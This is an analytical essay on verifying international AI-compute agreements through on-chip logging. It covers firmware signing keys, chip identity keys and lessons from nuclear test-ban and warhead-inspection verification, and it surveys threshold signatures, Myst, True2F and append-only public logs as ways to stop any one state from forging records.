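Revoking a certificate is fairly simple. The issuing authority marks it as revoked, and anyone who checks with the authority stops accepting it. But a chip does not check with an authority when it starts up. A Kunpeng processor, for example, relies on the hash in its own fuses, which cannot be reset. Huawei's *efuse-tool工具介绍*, a guide to burning fuses on Ascend devices, warns that the change is irreversible.

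Baker and colleagues do not go through the transfer step by step, but on a chip with spare fuses it could work like this:

1. The verifier examines the firmware and signs it with its own key.
2. An inspector burns the hash of the verifier's public key into an empty set of fuses.
3. The chip restarts with the newly signed firmware, to show that it works.
4. The inspector burns one more fuse, which makes the start-up code reject the vendor's key from then on.
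5. The chip includes the state of these fuses in its attestation reports, so that the verifier can confirm the change from a distance.

The chip must receive other firmware before it rejects the vendor's key, or it could not start at all. The transfer would also solve the problem that older firmware without logging poses for Shavit's scheme, because the chip would no longer accept the vendor's signatures on that firmware.

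The start-up code has to support all this from the beginning. Baker and colleagues note that manufacturers often burn this code into the chip permanently, so no later update could add a second set of fuses or a way to reject the first.

Some commercial products already give customers part of this control. Huawei lets buyers of one of its network cards load their own public key and run firmware they have signed. Kunpeng customers can add their own certificates for checks on the operating system, but the firmware beneath it, where a treaty would need control, must pass checks that lead back to Huawei's key. BlueField-3, an NVIDIA network processor, has spare slots for customers' certificates, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. These slots let a customer vouch for the device's identity but not approve its firmware.

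After a transfer, the verifier would still have to understand the firmware before signing it, and the vendor may not want to disclose the source code. The verifier would also need new reference hashes. Baker and colleagues suggest that both states produce these together by simulating a compliant start-up inside a confidential computing system that keeps the host state's code private.

Firmware takes part in its own attestation, so malicious firmware might report a harmless hash. Baker and colleagues think that ruling this out may require inspectors to take some chips apart and scan the memory that holds the firmware, perhaps only the part that runs first. Whoever received the vendor's authority could also abuse it, or refuse to sign an urgent security fix.

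The most serious gap is that someone could copy the device identity keys at the factory. Anyone with a copy could forge attestation reports and records, no matter who approves firmware. Revocation would stop them only if someone knew about the copy, and copying leaves no trace on the chip.

The chip could create a new identity key, but the verifier would need proof that the new key belonged to that chip. Signing the new key with the old one would not prove this, because anyone with a copy of the old key could use it to certify a new key of their own. Baker and colleagues describe secure key generation as a challenge when neither the designer nor the manufacturer is trustworthy, but leave it unsolved.

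### Where the keys come from

A factory can generate a key on an outside computer and write it into the chip, a method called key injection. *ZTEE*, an article from the blockchain infrastructure company Flashbots, rejects this method because whoever generates the key can keep a copy. No one can tell from a fused key whether it was generated inside the chip or on an outside computer.

Alternatively, a random number generator on the chip can turn electrical noise into a key. Flashbots describes storage wired so that only the generator can write to it. As many as ten parties may handle a chip during packaging, testing and delivery, and one of them might extract a key that already exists. If the chip generates its key only after it reaches the operator, there is no key for those parties to extract.

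A chip can also derive a key from its own physical irregularities. Two transistors with the same design respond slightly differently to the same voltage, and no factory can control these differences. A circuit called a physical unclonable function, or PUF, measures them and turns them into a key. It regenerates the key each time the chip starts, correcting for heat and voltage, so the chip never has to store it.

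*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) prefers physical unclonable functions (PUFs) to fuses because an attacker with a microscope may be able to read fuses, whereas probing most PUFs should destroy the key. Engineers call PUFs "manufacturer resistant" because the manufacturer can neither choose nor predict the key. The manufacturer could still read it through a test circuit, since the key exists as soon as the factory has made the chip. Bellemare also says that the limits of PUFs need further study. Flashbots favours combining a key created late with a key tied to the chip's physical structure, so that an attacker would need both.

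Creating keys in the field would remove the threat from the factory in the earlier example. When the chip arrived in China, it would generate a new identity key in front of American and Chinese inspectors, who would add its public half to the register. Any key copied in Taiwan would then be useless. The inspectors would have to make sure the public key came from the chip. If China supplied the test equipment, a computer hidden inside it could generate the key and keep the secret half.

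This method needs a chip with a suitable generator and somewhere to store the new key. The H100's identity key is permanent. Its firmware could create a separate key for signing records, but a key in ordinary memory would be lost whenever the power went off, and the inspectors would have to return to register another. The chip could instead encrypt the new key and save it on a disk, but if the encryption depended on the permanent key, anyone with a copy of the permanent key could decrypt the new one.

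The designer could also have rigged the generator. A rigged generator might encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret that only the designer knows, instead of using electrical noise. Flashbots suggests sampling a generator's output to check that it looks random. This output would pass, but the designer could work out every key. Both states could supply random numbers for the chip to mix in, which would defeat a designer who had rigged only the generator. Inspectors would have to examine the mixing circuit itself to find out whether the designer had also rigged it to ignore those numbers.

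## How did arms control trust instruments on a rival's soil?

Decades before anyone proposed logging AI chips, nuclear arms control faced the problem of how a verifier can trust readings from an instrument that the monitored state can physically access. Under a nuclear test ban, a state has to accept seismic stations on its territory that report to its rivals. When a state dismantles a warhead under a treaty, inspectors may need to place a radiation detector beside it.

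### Seismic data and the subliminal channel

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, spent years on the problem of trusting seismic data from a station on a rival's soil. A buried seismometer records vibrations from underground explosions, but the host state could cut an explosion out of the recording or replay the recording of a quiet day. To prevent this, the verifier could seal a secret key inside the station and have the station encrypt everything it sends. But the host state would then see only scrambled data leaving its territory, and could not tell whether all of it came from the seismometer.

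A compromise is to send the readings unencrypted, along with a short authentication code that the station computes from the readings and a secret key. The host state can read the data but cannot compute a valid code for altered data. In the simplest version, however, the verifier checks the code with a copy of the same key, so it could forge a recording of an explosion. A third country could not tell which side was lying.

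In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons proposed chaining two or more authentication channels. Suppose the United States and the Soviet Union each contributed a channel, with its own key, to a station on Soviet soil. A forger would need both keys, so each side would have to trust only the part it had contributed. Neither side could weaken the other's confidence by acting alone, and the data could also convince an outside arbiter. Simmons considered this a complete technical solution, but he assumed that the instrument worked and that a cheat could only manipulate the data, so his solution does not cover a rigged sensor.

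The host state also had reason to worry that an authentication code could contain a hidden message, since the code looks like random digits to anyone without the key. Simmons used the term "subliminal channel" for a way to hide a message inside a valid signature or authentication code.

In one common family of signatures, the signer is supposed to choose a new random number for each signature, but a rigged device can use a hidden message instead. In a miniature example, the signing key is 7, the hash of the data is 5, and the hidden message is 3. The first half of the signature is 2<sup>3</sup> = 8. The device then sets the second half to 2, so that 2 × 3 and 5 + 7 × 8 leave the same remainder, 6, after division by 11.

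The signature "8, 2" passes the check with the public key. A receiver who has a copy of the signing key can calculate that 5 + 7 × 8 leaves a remainder of 6. Twice the unknown number must leave the same remainder, so the number is 3. With full-size keys, each signature could carry about 32 bytes, and the host state could not distinguish them from a random number. Even without sharing its key, a device could leak a few bits by trying random numbers until the signature ended in the right digit. Later protocols prevent this by taking the choice of random number away from the signer.

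Simmons later wrote that he had discovered the channel in a scheme for verifying SALT II, a US-Soviet agreement on missiles. According to ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the NSA thought the channel would work in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice. Parts of the story are uncertain, because Simmons wrote it down about twenty years afterwards, using some notes he no longer understood, and a reader of the blog who knows about Cold War missiles doubts his account of the background. The mathematics holds regardless of the history, and it applies equally to a chip that signs weight commitments.

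### How the test-ban organisation signs its data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, operates most of the planned monitoring stations. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a 1996 Sandia paper, recommended public-key signatures for a treaty with many members because every member can check the signatures without being able to forge them.

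Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how a monitoring station signs its data. A security token, a small device for protecting keys, generates the station's key pair. The operator uploads the public key to a certificate authority through the CTBTO's website, and the station then signs each block of data. The data centre in Vienna and the member states' data centres check the signatures.

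Key custody is therefore split between the station's operators, who look after the token in the host state, and the organisation, which controls the certificates and can revoke them. States nominate the operators, and CTBTO's April 2026 course, *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, taught them to generate keys and install certificates. The organisation also relies on outside suppliers. CTBTO's *Public Key Infrastructure Replacement, Migration, and managed Support Services* (2026) invited companies to replace the system that manages the certificates for its 337-station network. Suppliers had to come from states that had signed the treaty, but this rule does not exclude a rival's companies, because the United States, Russia and China have all signed.

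The CTBTO has several ways to notice tampering. Operators keep the equipment in a locked vault, cabinet or building with an intrusion switch, and the station reports the switch's state to Vienna. Analysts look for sudden changes in a station's background readings and compare its signals with those of other stations. If a signature fails, the data centre does not use the data to detect events, so an unsigned forgery cannot trigger a false accusation. A host state could deliberately break its own signatures to keep data about an explosion from being used, but everyone would see the failures, and stations in other countries would still record the explosion.

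The stations also authenticate incoming commands, as Draelos had advised in *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*. Otherwise, someone could send a forged command to start a calibration just before a test.

Around 2000, *Certification of U. S. International Monitoring System Stations*, by Herrington, Rembold and colleagues, reported problems with authentication at the stations, partly because manufacturers and operators had not received detailed specifications. Sandia's engineers tested signing devices in a simulated station, checking their physical security, intrusion alarms and whether someone could change their keys remotely. They also rehearsed the official inspections, including power failures and the loss of the GPS signal. After this preparation, a station in Nevada passed its inspection.

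A signature protects the data only from the moment of signing. If the host state interferes with the sensor, the station will sign false readings, much as a chip with altered firmware would sign the hash of the wrong weights. *Putting the CTBT into practice* points out, however, that many seismic stations cover overlapping areas, so a host state that hid an explosion at one station would still have to explain the recordings from others. Weight commitments have no such cross-check. A data centre's electricity use may show that its chips are busy, but no instrument in another country can record which weights they are running.

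### Inspecting a warhead without learning its design

Warhead inspection is closer to the AI case because no distant station can check the result. The verifier depends on a single detector beside the weapon, and the detector's raw readings could reveal how the weapon works.

In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) divide the work between the two sides. The host state handles certification, checking that the instrument is safe to use near a weapon and does not store or transmit secrets. The verifier handles authentication, checking that the instrument works as intended and that nobody has tampered with it. In *Authentication in Arms Control*, Tolk (2015) also uses "authentication" for data, where the verifier must know that the readings came from the right instrument at the right time and that nobody has changed them since.

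The two tasks conflict because a host state that opens the instrument to certify it could also alter it. Under New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, inspectors who supplied their own equipment had to send it 30 days in advance. The host state could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling it while an inspector watched, and then stored it between inspections. This arrangement worked because the instruments were simple. They only counted neutrons, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear, and inspectors tested them by checking that they responded to a radioactive source. New START has since expired, and *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) notes that no nuclear arms control agreement is now in force.

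Confirming that an object is a warhead takes more detailed measurements. Researchers have tried to keep these secret with an information barrier, a system that processes the readings internally and displays only "pass" or "fail". Some barriers check attributes, such as whether the object contains a minimum amount of plutonium. Others compare the object's radiation with a template recorded from a genuine warhead. Templates allow simpler detectors and faster measurements, but someone has to store the template, which is itself secret.

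Kütt and Glaser review the main prototypes and add their own, IBX II, in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019).

| System | Who developed it | What it checks | Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Brookhaven National Laboratory, from the late 1980s | Attributes | An Intel 186 processor with custom software and no general-purpose operating system |
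| AMS/IB | US researchers, for a project with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency | Six attributes | Four computers that collect data and a fifth that combines it |
| TRIS | Sandia | Match with a template | Two computers in a tamper-proof enclosure, running a version of DOS |
| UK-Norway barrier | Britain and Norway, from 2007 | The presence of cobalt-60 in the first version; the ratio of two plutonium isotopes in the second | A modern 8-bit processor with open-source software in the second version |
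| IBX II | Kütt and Glaser | Match with a template | An Apple IIe computer from the early 1980s |

Several of these systems could make the required measurements, and TRIS has measured real nuclear weapons, but getting both sides to trust them was difficult. The host state must trust a barrier enough to allow it near a secret object, and the verifier must have high confidence in the result. Kütt and Glaser found that, after thirty years of research, no system had met both conditions at once. Developers had struggled to show that their electronics contained no hidden switches or leaks, and no method of proving this was generally accepted.

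Later exercises have not settled the problem of authentication. In 2020 a partnership of four countries published a report on its LETTERPRESS exercise, which concentrated on verification more than authentication. In 2022 the partnership held a demonstration of how both sides could gain confidence in hardware, software and data. Vavrek and colleagues, writing after both, still describe authentication as an open problem. People are part of the difficulty. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2010) asked whether a host state might use distraction or sleight of hand to undermine the process, which nobody had yet studied.

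### Identical copies, random tests and old processors

One way to ease the conflict is to make several identical instruments, choose one at random for the inspection and take some of the others apart. Suppose the host state has secretly altered one of ten copies. The inspectors have a one in ten chance of using that copy and, if they dismantle the other nine, a nine in ten chance of taking it apart. Altering all ten would guarantee a false reading, but the inspectors would then be certain to dismantle an altered copy.

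Random selection also helps protect signing keys. If every copy has a different key, revealing the key of a dismantled copy does no harm, because that copy never goes into service. But the method works only if the examiners can recognise an alteration and nobody can tamper with the copy chosen for service afterwards.

Vavrek and colleagues tested another way to check an instrument, without taking it apart. The verifier runs the instrument with a secret sequence of random settings and records the results. After the host state has had the instrument, the verifier repeats the sequence. A large difference between the two sets of results suggests tampering. This tests the hardware, firmware and software together, whereas a hash of the main program would not detect a change to another file that the program loads.

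They tested it on a gamma-ray detector with two planted attacks. The first attack added 10% to the radiation count between 2 and 3 pm, to hide the removal of 10% of a warhead's nuclear material. The verifier's random settings included the clock, so 38 of 100 repeated measurements crossed the alarm threshold. None did on an untouched instrument. The second attack adjusted any count that looked wrong for a genuine warhead. It set off the alarm in 70 of 100 measurements, but the untouched instrument also produced one apparent false alarm, even though the researchers had doubled the threshold.

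The test used caesium, so it would miss an attack that starts only when the detector identifies plutonium or weapons-grade uranium. A hardware Trojan in an AI chip could go undetected in the same way if it were triggered only by a pattern that testers never tried. The method is also poorly suited to information barriers, which have few settings to vary and reveal only a few bits.

Kütt and Glaser tried to make the electronics simple enough to trust. The Apple IIe they used contains a 6502 processor, a 1970s design with only 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a replica from separate transistors. A processor made forty years ago is also unlikely to contain a backdoor for defeating an inspection system designed long afterward, and it has little spare capacity for hidden software.

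IBX II sorts gamma rays into twelve energy ranges and compares the counts with a template:

χ² = Σ (*M*<sub>i</sub> − *T*<sub>i</sub>)² / *T*<sub>i</sub>

Here *M*<sub>i</sub> is the measured count in range *i* and *T*<sub>i</sub> is the template's count. If the template has 10,000 counts in one range and the detector records 10,500, that range adds 25 to the total. Kütt and Glaser set the limit for a match at 100, although in a treaty the two sides would negotiate it. They used cobalt-60 as the genuine item and added a weak caesium source to represent a fake. The system clearly separated the two in 150 measurements of each. A measurement takes two or three minutes.

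This shows that an old processor is powerful enough, but not that two rivals would trust it. A host state could put a modern chip in an old case, so Kütt and Glaser planned to study how to confirm the circuit with X-ray microscopy or establish the age of the parts. Their prototype also needs a newly built board to digitise the detector's signal, and both sides would have to examine that too.

### How far does the comparison hold?

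An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, roughly 19 million times as many as a 6502. If researchers could not agree on how to authenticate a detector with a 1990s processor, they are unlikely to find it easier with an AI chip.

Replacing the AI chip's logging hardware with vintage electronics would not work either, because the 6502 is far too slow. At 1 MHz, even if it could read a byte every clock cycle, it would need more than 11 days to read a trillion bytes of weights once. A very simple processor might still guard the signing key and sign hashes that faster hardware computed. That would help with authenticity but not with binding, since the faster hardware could still hash the wrong weights.

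A radiation detector is also separate from the warhead it measures. In on-chip logging, the chip that runs the model also produces the evidence about it, so the host state cannot give the verifier the instrument without giving up the chip. An inspection lasts hours and both sides can watch, whereas AI chips would run for years in the host state's building. They would be more like seismic stations with no others nearby to check their readings against.

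The large number of chips helps inspectors because they can dismantle a random sample. If a host state had altered 1% of 100,000 chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. The verifier could also repeat part of the job on a trusted cluster like the one in Shavit's scheme, which would provide a check that does not depend on the original chip.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, draws a fairly hopeful lesson from the nuclear record. He finds no known major failure in the strongest verification systems for nuclear materials, missiles or tests. He argues that enough preparation would reduce the main foreseeable difficulties of checking AI chips to a level that states have managed before. This includes developing secure ways to inspect hardware without exposing private data, and starting with a limited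 system that states can expand later.

That record supports inspections in general more strongly than it supports relying on a chip's root of trust. The successful systems used satellites, simple measurements, declared inventories and networks of sensors, and none depended on proving that a complex processor in a rival's hands could be trusted. Baker also describes how early nuclear inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while under inspection. Similarly, a perfect log from declared chips would not reveal undeclared ones.

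### How strong an adversary should a treaty assume?

No instrument removes all doubt, so governments have to decide how much they can accept. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a full test ban, and the United States asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that both numbers were based on political judgement rather than seismology. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. In the 1980s, according to van der Vink and Paine, opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainty in seismic monitoring as a fatal flaw.

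Daley expects AI verification to produce a vicious circle. A host state that fears spying will restrict access, which leaves the verifier less certain. Domestic critics then demand stricter checks, which make spying easier. Better AI monitoring could make agreement harder, because the same analysis that detects a forbidden training run could also infer a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking records.

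To slow this down, Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that the host state should be able to check what a monitoring channel has collected, kept and disclosed. No one has yet shown that AI monitoring can achieve this against a hostile state. Daley also wants experts to test claims about evasion under conditions both sides agreed in advance, so that critics cannot treat every imaginable attack as a proven defect. Monitoring also needs to be fast, because discovering a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model provides no warning.

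*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues against planning verification around the worst case. The more dangerous a technology is, the harder governments find it to set worst cases aside. American planners, for example, never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. Uncertainty about what a rival can do may also lead to damaging decisions. Panda and McKeon say that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, and they advise technical experts to prepare now, even if an agreement looks unlikely.

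In their work on verifying warheads, Vavrek and colleagues assume that a host state can defeat most seals, locks and passwords without detection. They therefore want to combine several imperfect methods that together make cheating too difficult or expensive. By that standard, a weight log could be worth having even if a rival could forge some of its records.

How much risk is acceptable depends on how much one successful attack would compromise. A state that wants to pass off ten fake warheads has to build all ten and get each past an inspection, and a state that tampers with chips one at a time runs a new risk with each chip. But if a state stole a copy of a factory's whole set of device identity keys, it could forge records for every chip on the list with almost no extra effort. That makes planning for the worst adversary much easier to justify for keys like these.

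## Can signing be shared so that no one party can forge a log?

Anyone who copies a signing key that works on its own can forge signatures with it. If a signature needs contributions from several devices supplied by rival parties, a thief who copies one key cannot forge a signature. Simmons's seismic station with two authentication channels was an early version of this idea. Cryptographers have since made it more flexible, and engineers have built working systems from ordinary commercial chips.

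### Three devices, one signature

Suppose a data centre has three signing devices, one supplied by the host state, one by the verifier and one by a third party. In the earlier toy example, the signing key was 27 and the signature on the hash 49 was 179. Now split 27 into three shares, 5, 9 and 13, and put one in each device. Each device raises 49 to the power of its share, divides by 187 and keeps the remainder. The results are 155, 185 and 70. Multiplying these and dividing by 187 again leaves 179, the same signature as before. The verifier checks it with the usual public key, although none of the devices contains the number 27. (Real shares are enormous random numbers that nobody could guess.)

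This version needs all three devices to sign. Any two can sign if the host state's device holds shares 5 and 9, the verifier's holds 9 and 13, and the third party's holds 13 and 5. Any two devices together then have all three shares, but each device alone lacks one.

The choice of threshold is a trade between forgery and obstruction:

| Devices needed to sign | Who could forge a record | Who could block a genuine record |
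|---|---|---|
| One of three | Any one party | Only all three together |
| Two of three | Any two parties together | Any two parties together |
| Three of three | Only all three together | Any one party |

If *k* of *n* devices must sign, forgery takes *k* dishonest parties and blocking takes *n* − *k* + 1. These numbers add up to *n* + 1, so for a given *n*, making forgery harder makes blocking easier. Making both harder requires adding independent parties, because two close allies count as one.

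*Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026) gives the example of a company that may want several employees to approve a large purchase without letting any one of them block it. This favours a threshold below the total number of signers.

The host state can always block signing by cutting the power, no matter how many of the three devices must sign. Requiring all three therefore gives new blocking power only to the verifier and the third party, and either could use it to make an honest host state look as if it were hiding records. If only two are required, the host state and the third party can complete the record without the verifier. But the third party would then decide every dispute, and it could help either the host state or the verifier forge records. Requiring all three is therefore better unless the host state and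 the verifier both trust the third party, in which case requiring two is better.

A joint signature also makes obstruction harder to trace. *FedPoP* (2025), a design for proving who helped to train a shared model, explains that threshold signatures hide which members of the group signed. If the three devices each attached an ordinary signature instead, the record would be slightly longer, but everyone could see whose signature was missing.

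Some systems that look like shared signing require several people to approve each request, but a single security module holds the complete key and signs the request. *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (2026) points out that anyone who gains unauthorised use of that module can bypass the approvals. In a treaty, the module would be the obvious target for an attacker trying to forge a log.

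### Different thresholds for different keys

AI proposals already include shared approval for firmware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a small "guarantee processor" that monitors an AI chip from inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could have the power to set the processor's rules.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives code for the group version. The processor hashes the proposed firmware, counts the valid signatures from different authorised signers, and installs the firmware once the count reaches *k*. Each signer produces an ordinary signature of their own, so the method needs no special mathematics and would work with any signature algorithm.

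In *Part III* of the same series, Aarne and Petrie's basic version requires every approving state to sign new firmware, which gives each one a veto. Major states would probably insist on this, because if a majority were enough, other states could agree on rules that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by one rival. The firmware expires after a fixed period, such as three months, so that everyone installs the latest rules. But one state could then refuse to sign any replacement and threaten to let everyone's chips lock when the firmware expires. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that a smaller group, such as a majority, could extend the existing firmware.

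They would set the threshold for operating licences lower still. A licence from any one of several major states could keep a chip running, so disabling it would take agreement among all of them. The rule for new firmware is the opposite because it guards against an unwanted change rather than an unwanted shutdown.

If the threshold is low, one state could join all the others in approving stricter firmware, then secretly sign an extension of the old version for its own data centres. The chips there would have no way to find out that a newer version exists. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting each state's signing key in a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so that nobody could secretly approve two versions for the same period.

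### Chips that would have to conspire

Anyone who creates a key and then splits it among devices knows the whole key, as whoever split 27 into shares did in the toy example. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) describes Myst, a system that doesn't need such a person. Myst combines chips from different suppliers and keeps its key secret as long as at least one chip in the group is uncompromised, even if nobody can tell which one.

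The chips create the key together:

1. Each chip picks a secret random number, calculates the matching public value, and sends the other chips a hash of that value.
2. Once every chip has all the hashes, they exchange the public values and check them against the hashes.
3. The chips add up the public values to get the group's public key. The signing key is the sum of the secret numbers, which no chip ever calculates.

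The hashes have to come first because otherwise a malicious chip could wait to see the other public values, then choose its own so that the total matched a signing key it already knew.

To sign a message, chip *i* calculates

σ<sub>i</sub> = *r*<sub>i</sub> − *x*<sub>i</sub>*e*

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is the chip's secret number, *r*<sub>i</sub> is a random number for this signature only, and *e* is a hash that depends on the message and on all the chips' random numbers. A computer outside the group adds up the results. Their sum is a complete signature, because it equals the total of the random numbers minus the signing key times *e*. Each chip must refuse to use the same random number twice, since two results with the same *r*<sub>i</sub> would let anyone calculate *x*<sub>i</sub>.

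Mavroudis and colleagues built a circuit board with 120 smart-card chips, arranged in 40 groups of three from different manufacturers. A signature took about 517 milliseconds, not counting 169 milliseconds of preparation that the chips can do in advance. Signing took no longer with ten chips in a group than with two, because the chips work at the same time. Creating a key with three chips took about 0.3 seconds longer than with one. With all 40 groups working, the board produced up to 77 signatures a second.

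A group of three chips that produces about 1.9 signatures a second is easily fast enough for Shavit's scheme. If 100,000 chips each take a snapshot every ten days, they produce 10,000 records a day, and the group could sign more than 160,000 in that time.

A commercial buyer using Myst relies on the chance that at least one chip supplier is uncompromised. If each of three suppliers has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that all three are is 0.1%. A treaty could give each side a firmer guarantee by having the host state and the verifier each supply a chip, so that each side could rely on its own. Mavroudis and colleagues note that their system can stay secure even if every chip is malicious, provided that the same adversary does not control them all, a condition that rival states are unusually likely to meet.

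All the chips in a group must sign, so any one of them can block a signature. Mavroudis and colleagues accepted this because a chip that stops working is easier to notice and replace than one that leaks secrets. They also trust an operator to choose the chips and load trustworthy software, whereas rival states would have to check the software together. Their security proof covers only a fixed number of signatures, so a treaty device that signed thousands of records would need a scheme with a stronger proof.

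### Checking a device that holds the whole key

An AI chip may have to sign records itself, with a key that is not split between parties. *True2F* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2019) shows how a second device can supervise this kind of signing without learning the key. The system was designed for USB tokens used to log in to websites. A token's maker could load it with a key the maker already knows, or rig it to leak its key through its signatures. Honest mistakes can also produce weak keys, as happened with a flaw in Infineon chips that affected millions of computers, passports and tokens.

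In True2F, the user's web browser supervises the token. To create a key, the browser picks a random number *v* and sends the token a hash that commits the browser to *v*. The token picks its own secret number *w* and sends back the matching public value. The browser reveals *v* only after it receives that value. The signing key is *v* + *w*, and the browser can calculate the public key from *v* and the token's public value without learning *w*.

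This partly solves the problem of a chip rigged to ignore the random numbers it is given. With True2F's method, a chip that ignored *v* could not make signatures that matched the public key, so the second device would detect this without anyone examining the circuit. A designer who could predict *w* would still not know *v*. In a treaty, the American and Chinese inspectors could each contribute a number, and neither number alone would reveal the key.

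For each signature, the token and browser repeat the procedure to create a random number, and the browser checks that the token used it. This closes the channel Simmons discovered, because the token can no longer replace the random number with a hidden message. The browser also chooses at random between two equally valid forms of the finished signature.

Dauterman and colleagues ran True2F on a token that Google's employees already used, changing only its firmware. Each login took the token 57 milliseconds instead of 23, and registering with a new website took 109 instead of 64. The whole login process, including the browser, was 16% slower.

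In a data centre, the host state could run the second device to make sure that a signing chip from the verifier was not leaking secrets. The chip could still leak information by varying how long it took to answer, although the second device could delay every answer to a fixed time. The chip could also leak information by choosing when to fail, but this would reveal only about ten bits over 1,023 signatures if the host state replaced the chip after its first failure. A hidden radio would be more serious, and only a physical inspection could find it.

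The chip still contains the whole key, so someone who extracted the key could forge records without the second device. This makes True2F weaker than a split key against a host state that has the chip in its own building.

Both prototypes use P-256, a common 256-bit elliptic curve of the kind that came into doubt in December 2026. Adding up shares works well for elliptic-curve signatures but is harder with ML-DSA, in which the signer must often discard an attempt and start again. Dauterman and colleagues left post-quantum signatures for future work. Until someone adapts these methods to them, separate signatures from each party are the safer choice.

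### Ceremonies and public logs

Some keys matter so much that their owners use them only in front of witnesses. DNSSEC, the system of signatures that protects internet address lookups, depends on a single root key. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, keeps this key in security modules at two sites in the United States. About four times a year it holds a ceremony to use the key, and at least three of the seven volunteers assigned to the site must help unlock the module. The participants follow a published script, and ICANN streams the ceremony online. In February 2020 a faulty safe delayed one ceremony by several days.

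A treaty could use similar ceremonies to approve firmware or to add chips' public keys to the register, but not to sign thousands of records a day. It would also have to change the equipment, because ICANN's volunteers unlock a module that contains the complete key and so have to trust that module. Rival states could replace the module with a group of chips like those in Myst, so that the complete key never exists in one place.

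Ceremonies protect a key while people are using it, but someone with a valid key can still show different records to different audiences. For example, China might give the United States one version of record 88 and an international inspectorate another, both with valid signatures. Neither recipient would notice unless they compared copies.

Websites faced a related problem in 2011, when attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates, and made valid certificates for Google's sites. Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, which puts certificates in public append-only logs. Whoever runs such a log can add entries, but nobody can remove or change one without being noticed.

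The logs use a hash tree. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one top hash remains. Changing any entry changes the top hash. To prove that the log contains an entry, the operator supplies the other hashes needed to recalculate the top hash, which takes 14 hashes for a log of 10,000 entries. A similar proof shows that today's log is yesterday's with new entries added. If two people receive different top hashes for the same day, the operator has shown them different logs.

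Under a treaty, a data centre could publish one top hash a day. China could not later replace record 88, and if the United States had signed the day's top hash, it could not deny receiving the record. Publishing only the top hash would hide the individual weight commitments from other countries. A similar log could expose a state that secretly signed two versions of its firmware, if chips refused any version not in the log. Petrie and Aarne point out that without such a log, it is hard to prove that a state has not signed something, since every device containing its key would have to supply evidence.

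Their nearest equivalent to a public log is a table of chips' public keys. Each party that monitors the factory would publish its own table, and outsiders could compare the tables. In the network monitoring design by Cankaya and colleagues, the host state and the verifier receive each hash at almost the same moment and can both record the time. The design also uses a commit-then-reveal exchange like True2F's to create random numbers that neither side controls.

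The other uses described here are extrapolations from different fields:

| Method | Source | Already in an AI verification proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Several states approve each firmware update | Petrie and Aarne; Aarne and Petrie | Yes |
| Both sides contribute to random numbers | Cankaya and colleagues | Yes, for network monitoring |
| Each party publishes a table of chips' public keys | Petrie and Aarne | Yes |
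| Rival suppliers' chips share the record-signing key | Mavroudis and colleagues | No; designed for commercial security hardware |
| A second device supervises key creation and signing | Dauterman and colleagues | No; designed for login tokens |
| States use important keys in a public ceremony | ICANN's DNSSEC ceremonies | No |
| An append-only log contains the weight commitments | Certificate Transparency | No |

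### A valid signature on a false record

Shared signing protects the signature from forgery but doesn't check whether the signed data is true. In the earlier example of altered firmware, the chip ran one set of weights but hashed another, harmless set. If the three signing devices receive that false hash, 9, they will produce the valid signature 15 even if all three follow the protocol. An append-only log would then preserve the false record permanently.

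Myst has this limitation too. Mavroudis and colleagues warn that if an attacker takes over a computer authorised to send requests to Myst, the chips will sign false statements, although their secrets will remain safe. Of the four properties, shared signing can strengthen authenticity, and a numbered public log can help with completeness by exposing gaps. Neither provides binding, the link between the hash and the weights that actually ran.

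To provide that link, the devices would have to check the computation before signing. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending everything through two guarantee processors that follow the same specification, one made by each bloc. If their outputs differed, the AI chip would lock. A backdoor in one processor could not change the record unless the other had a matching one. Aarne and Petrie think this might raise the cost of the security hardware from, say, 5% of the chip's cost to 10%. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs. Putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's might make that possible.

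With two processors, either bloc could shut down the AI chip by making its processor disagree with the other. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three and following the majority, which again raises the question of who supplies the third. Cankaya and colleagues avoid a jointly trusted processor by letting each side check the hashes of network traffic for itself.

Two guarantee processors can also produce the same false hash. If both read the weights from the AI chip's memory, and a hidden circuit in that chip gives them harmless weights instead of the real ones, their outputs will match and every device will sign.

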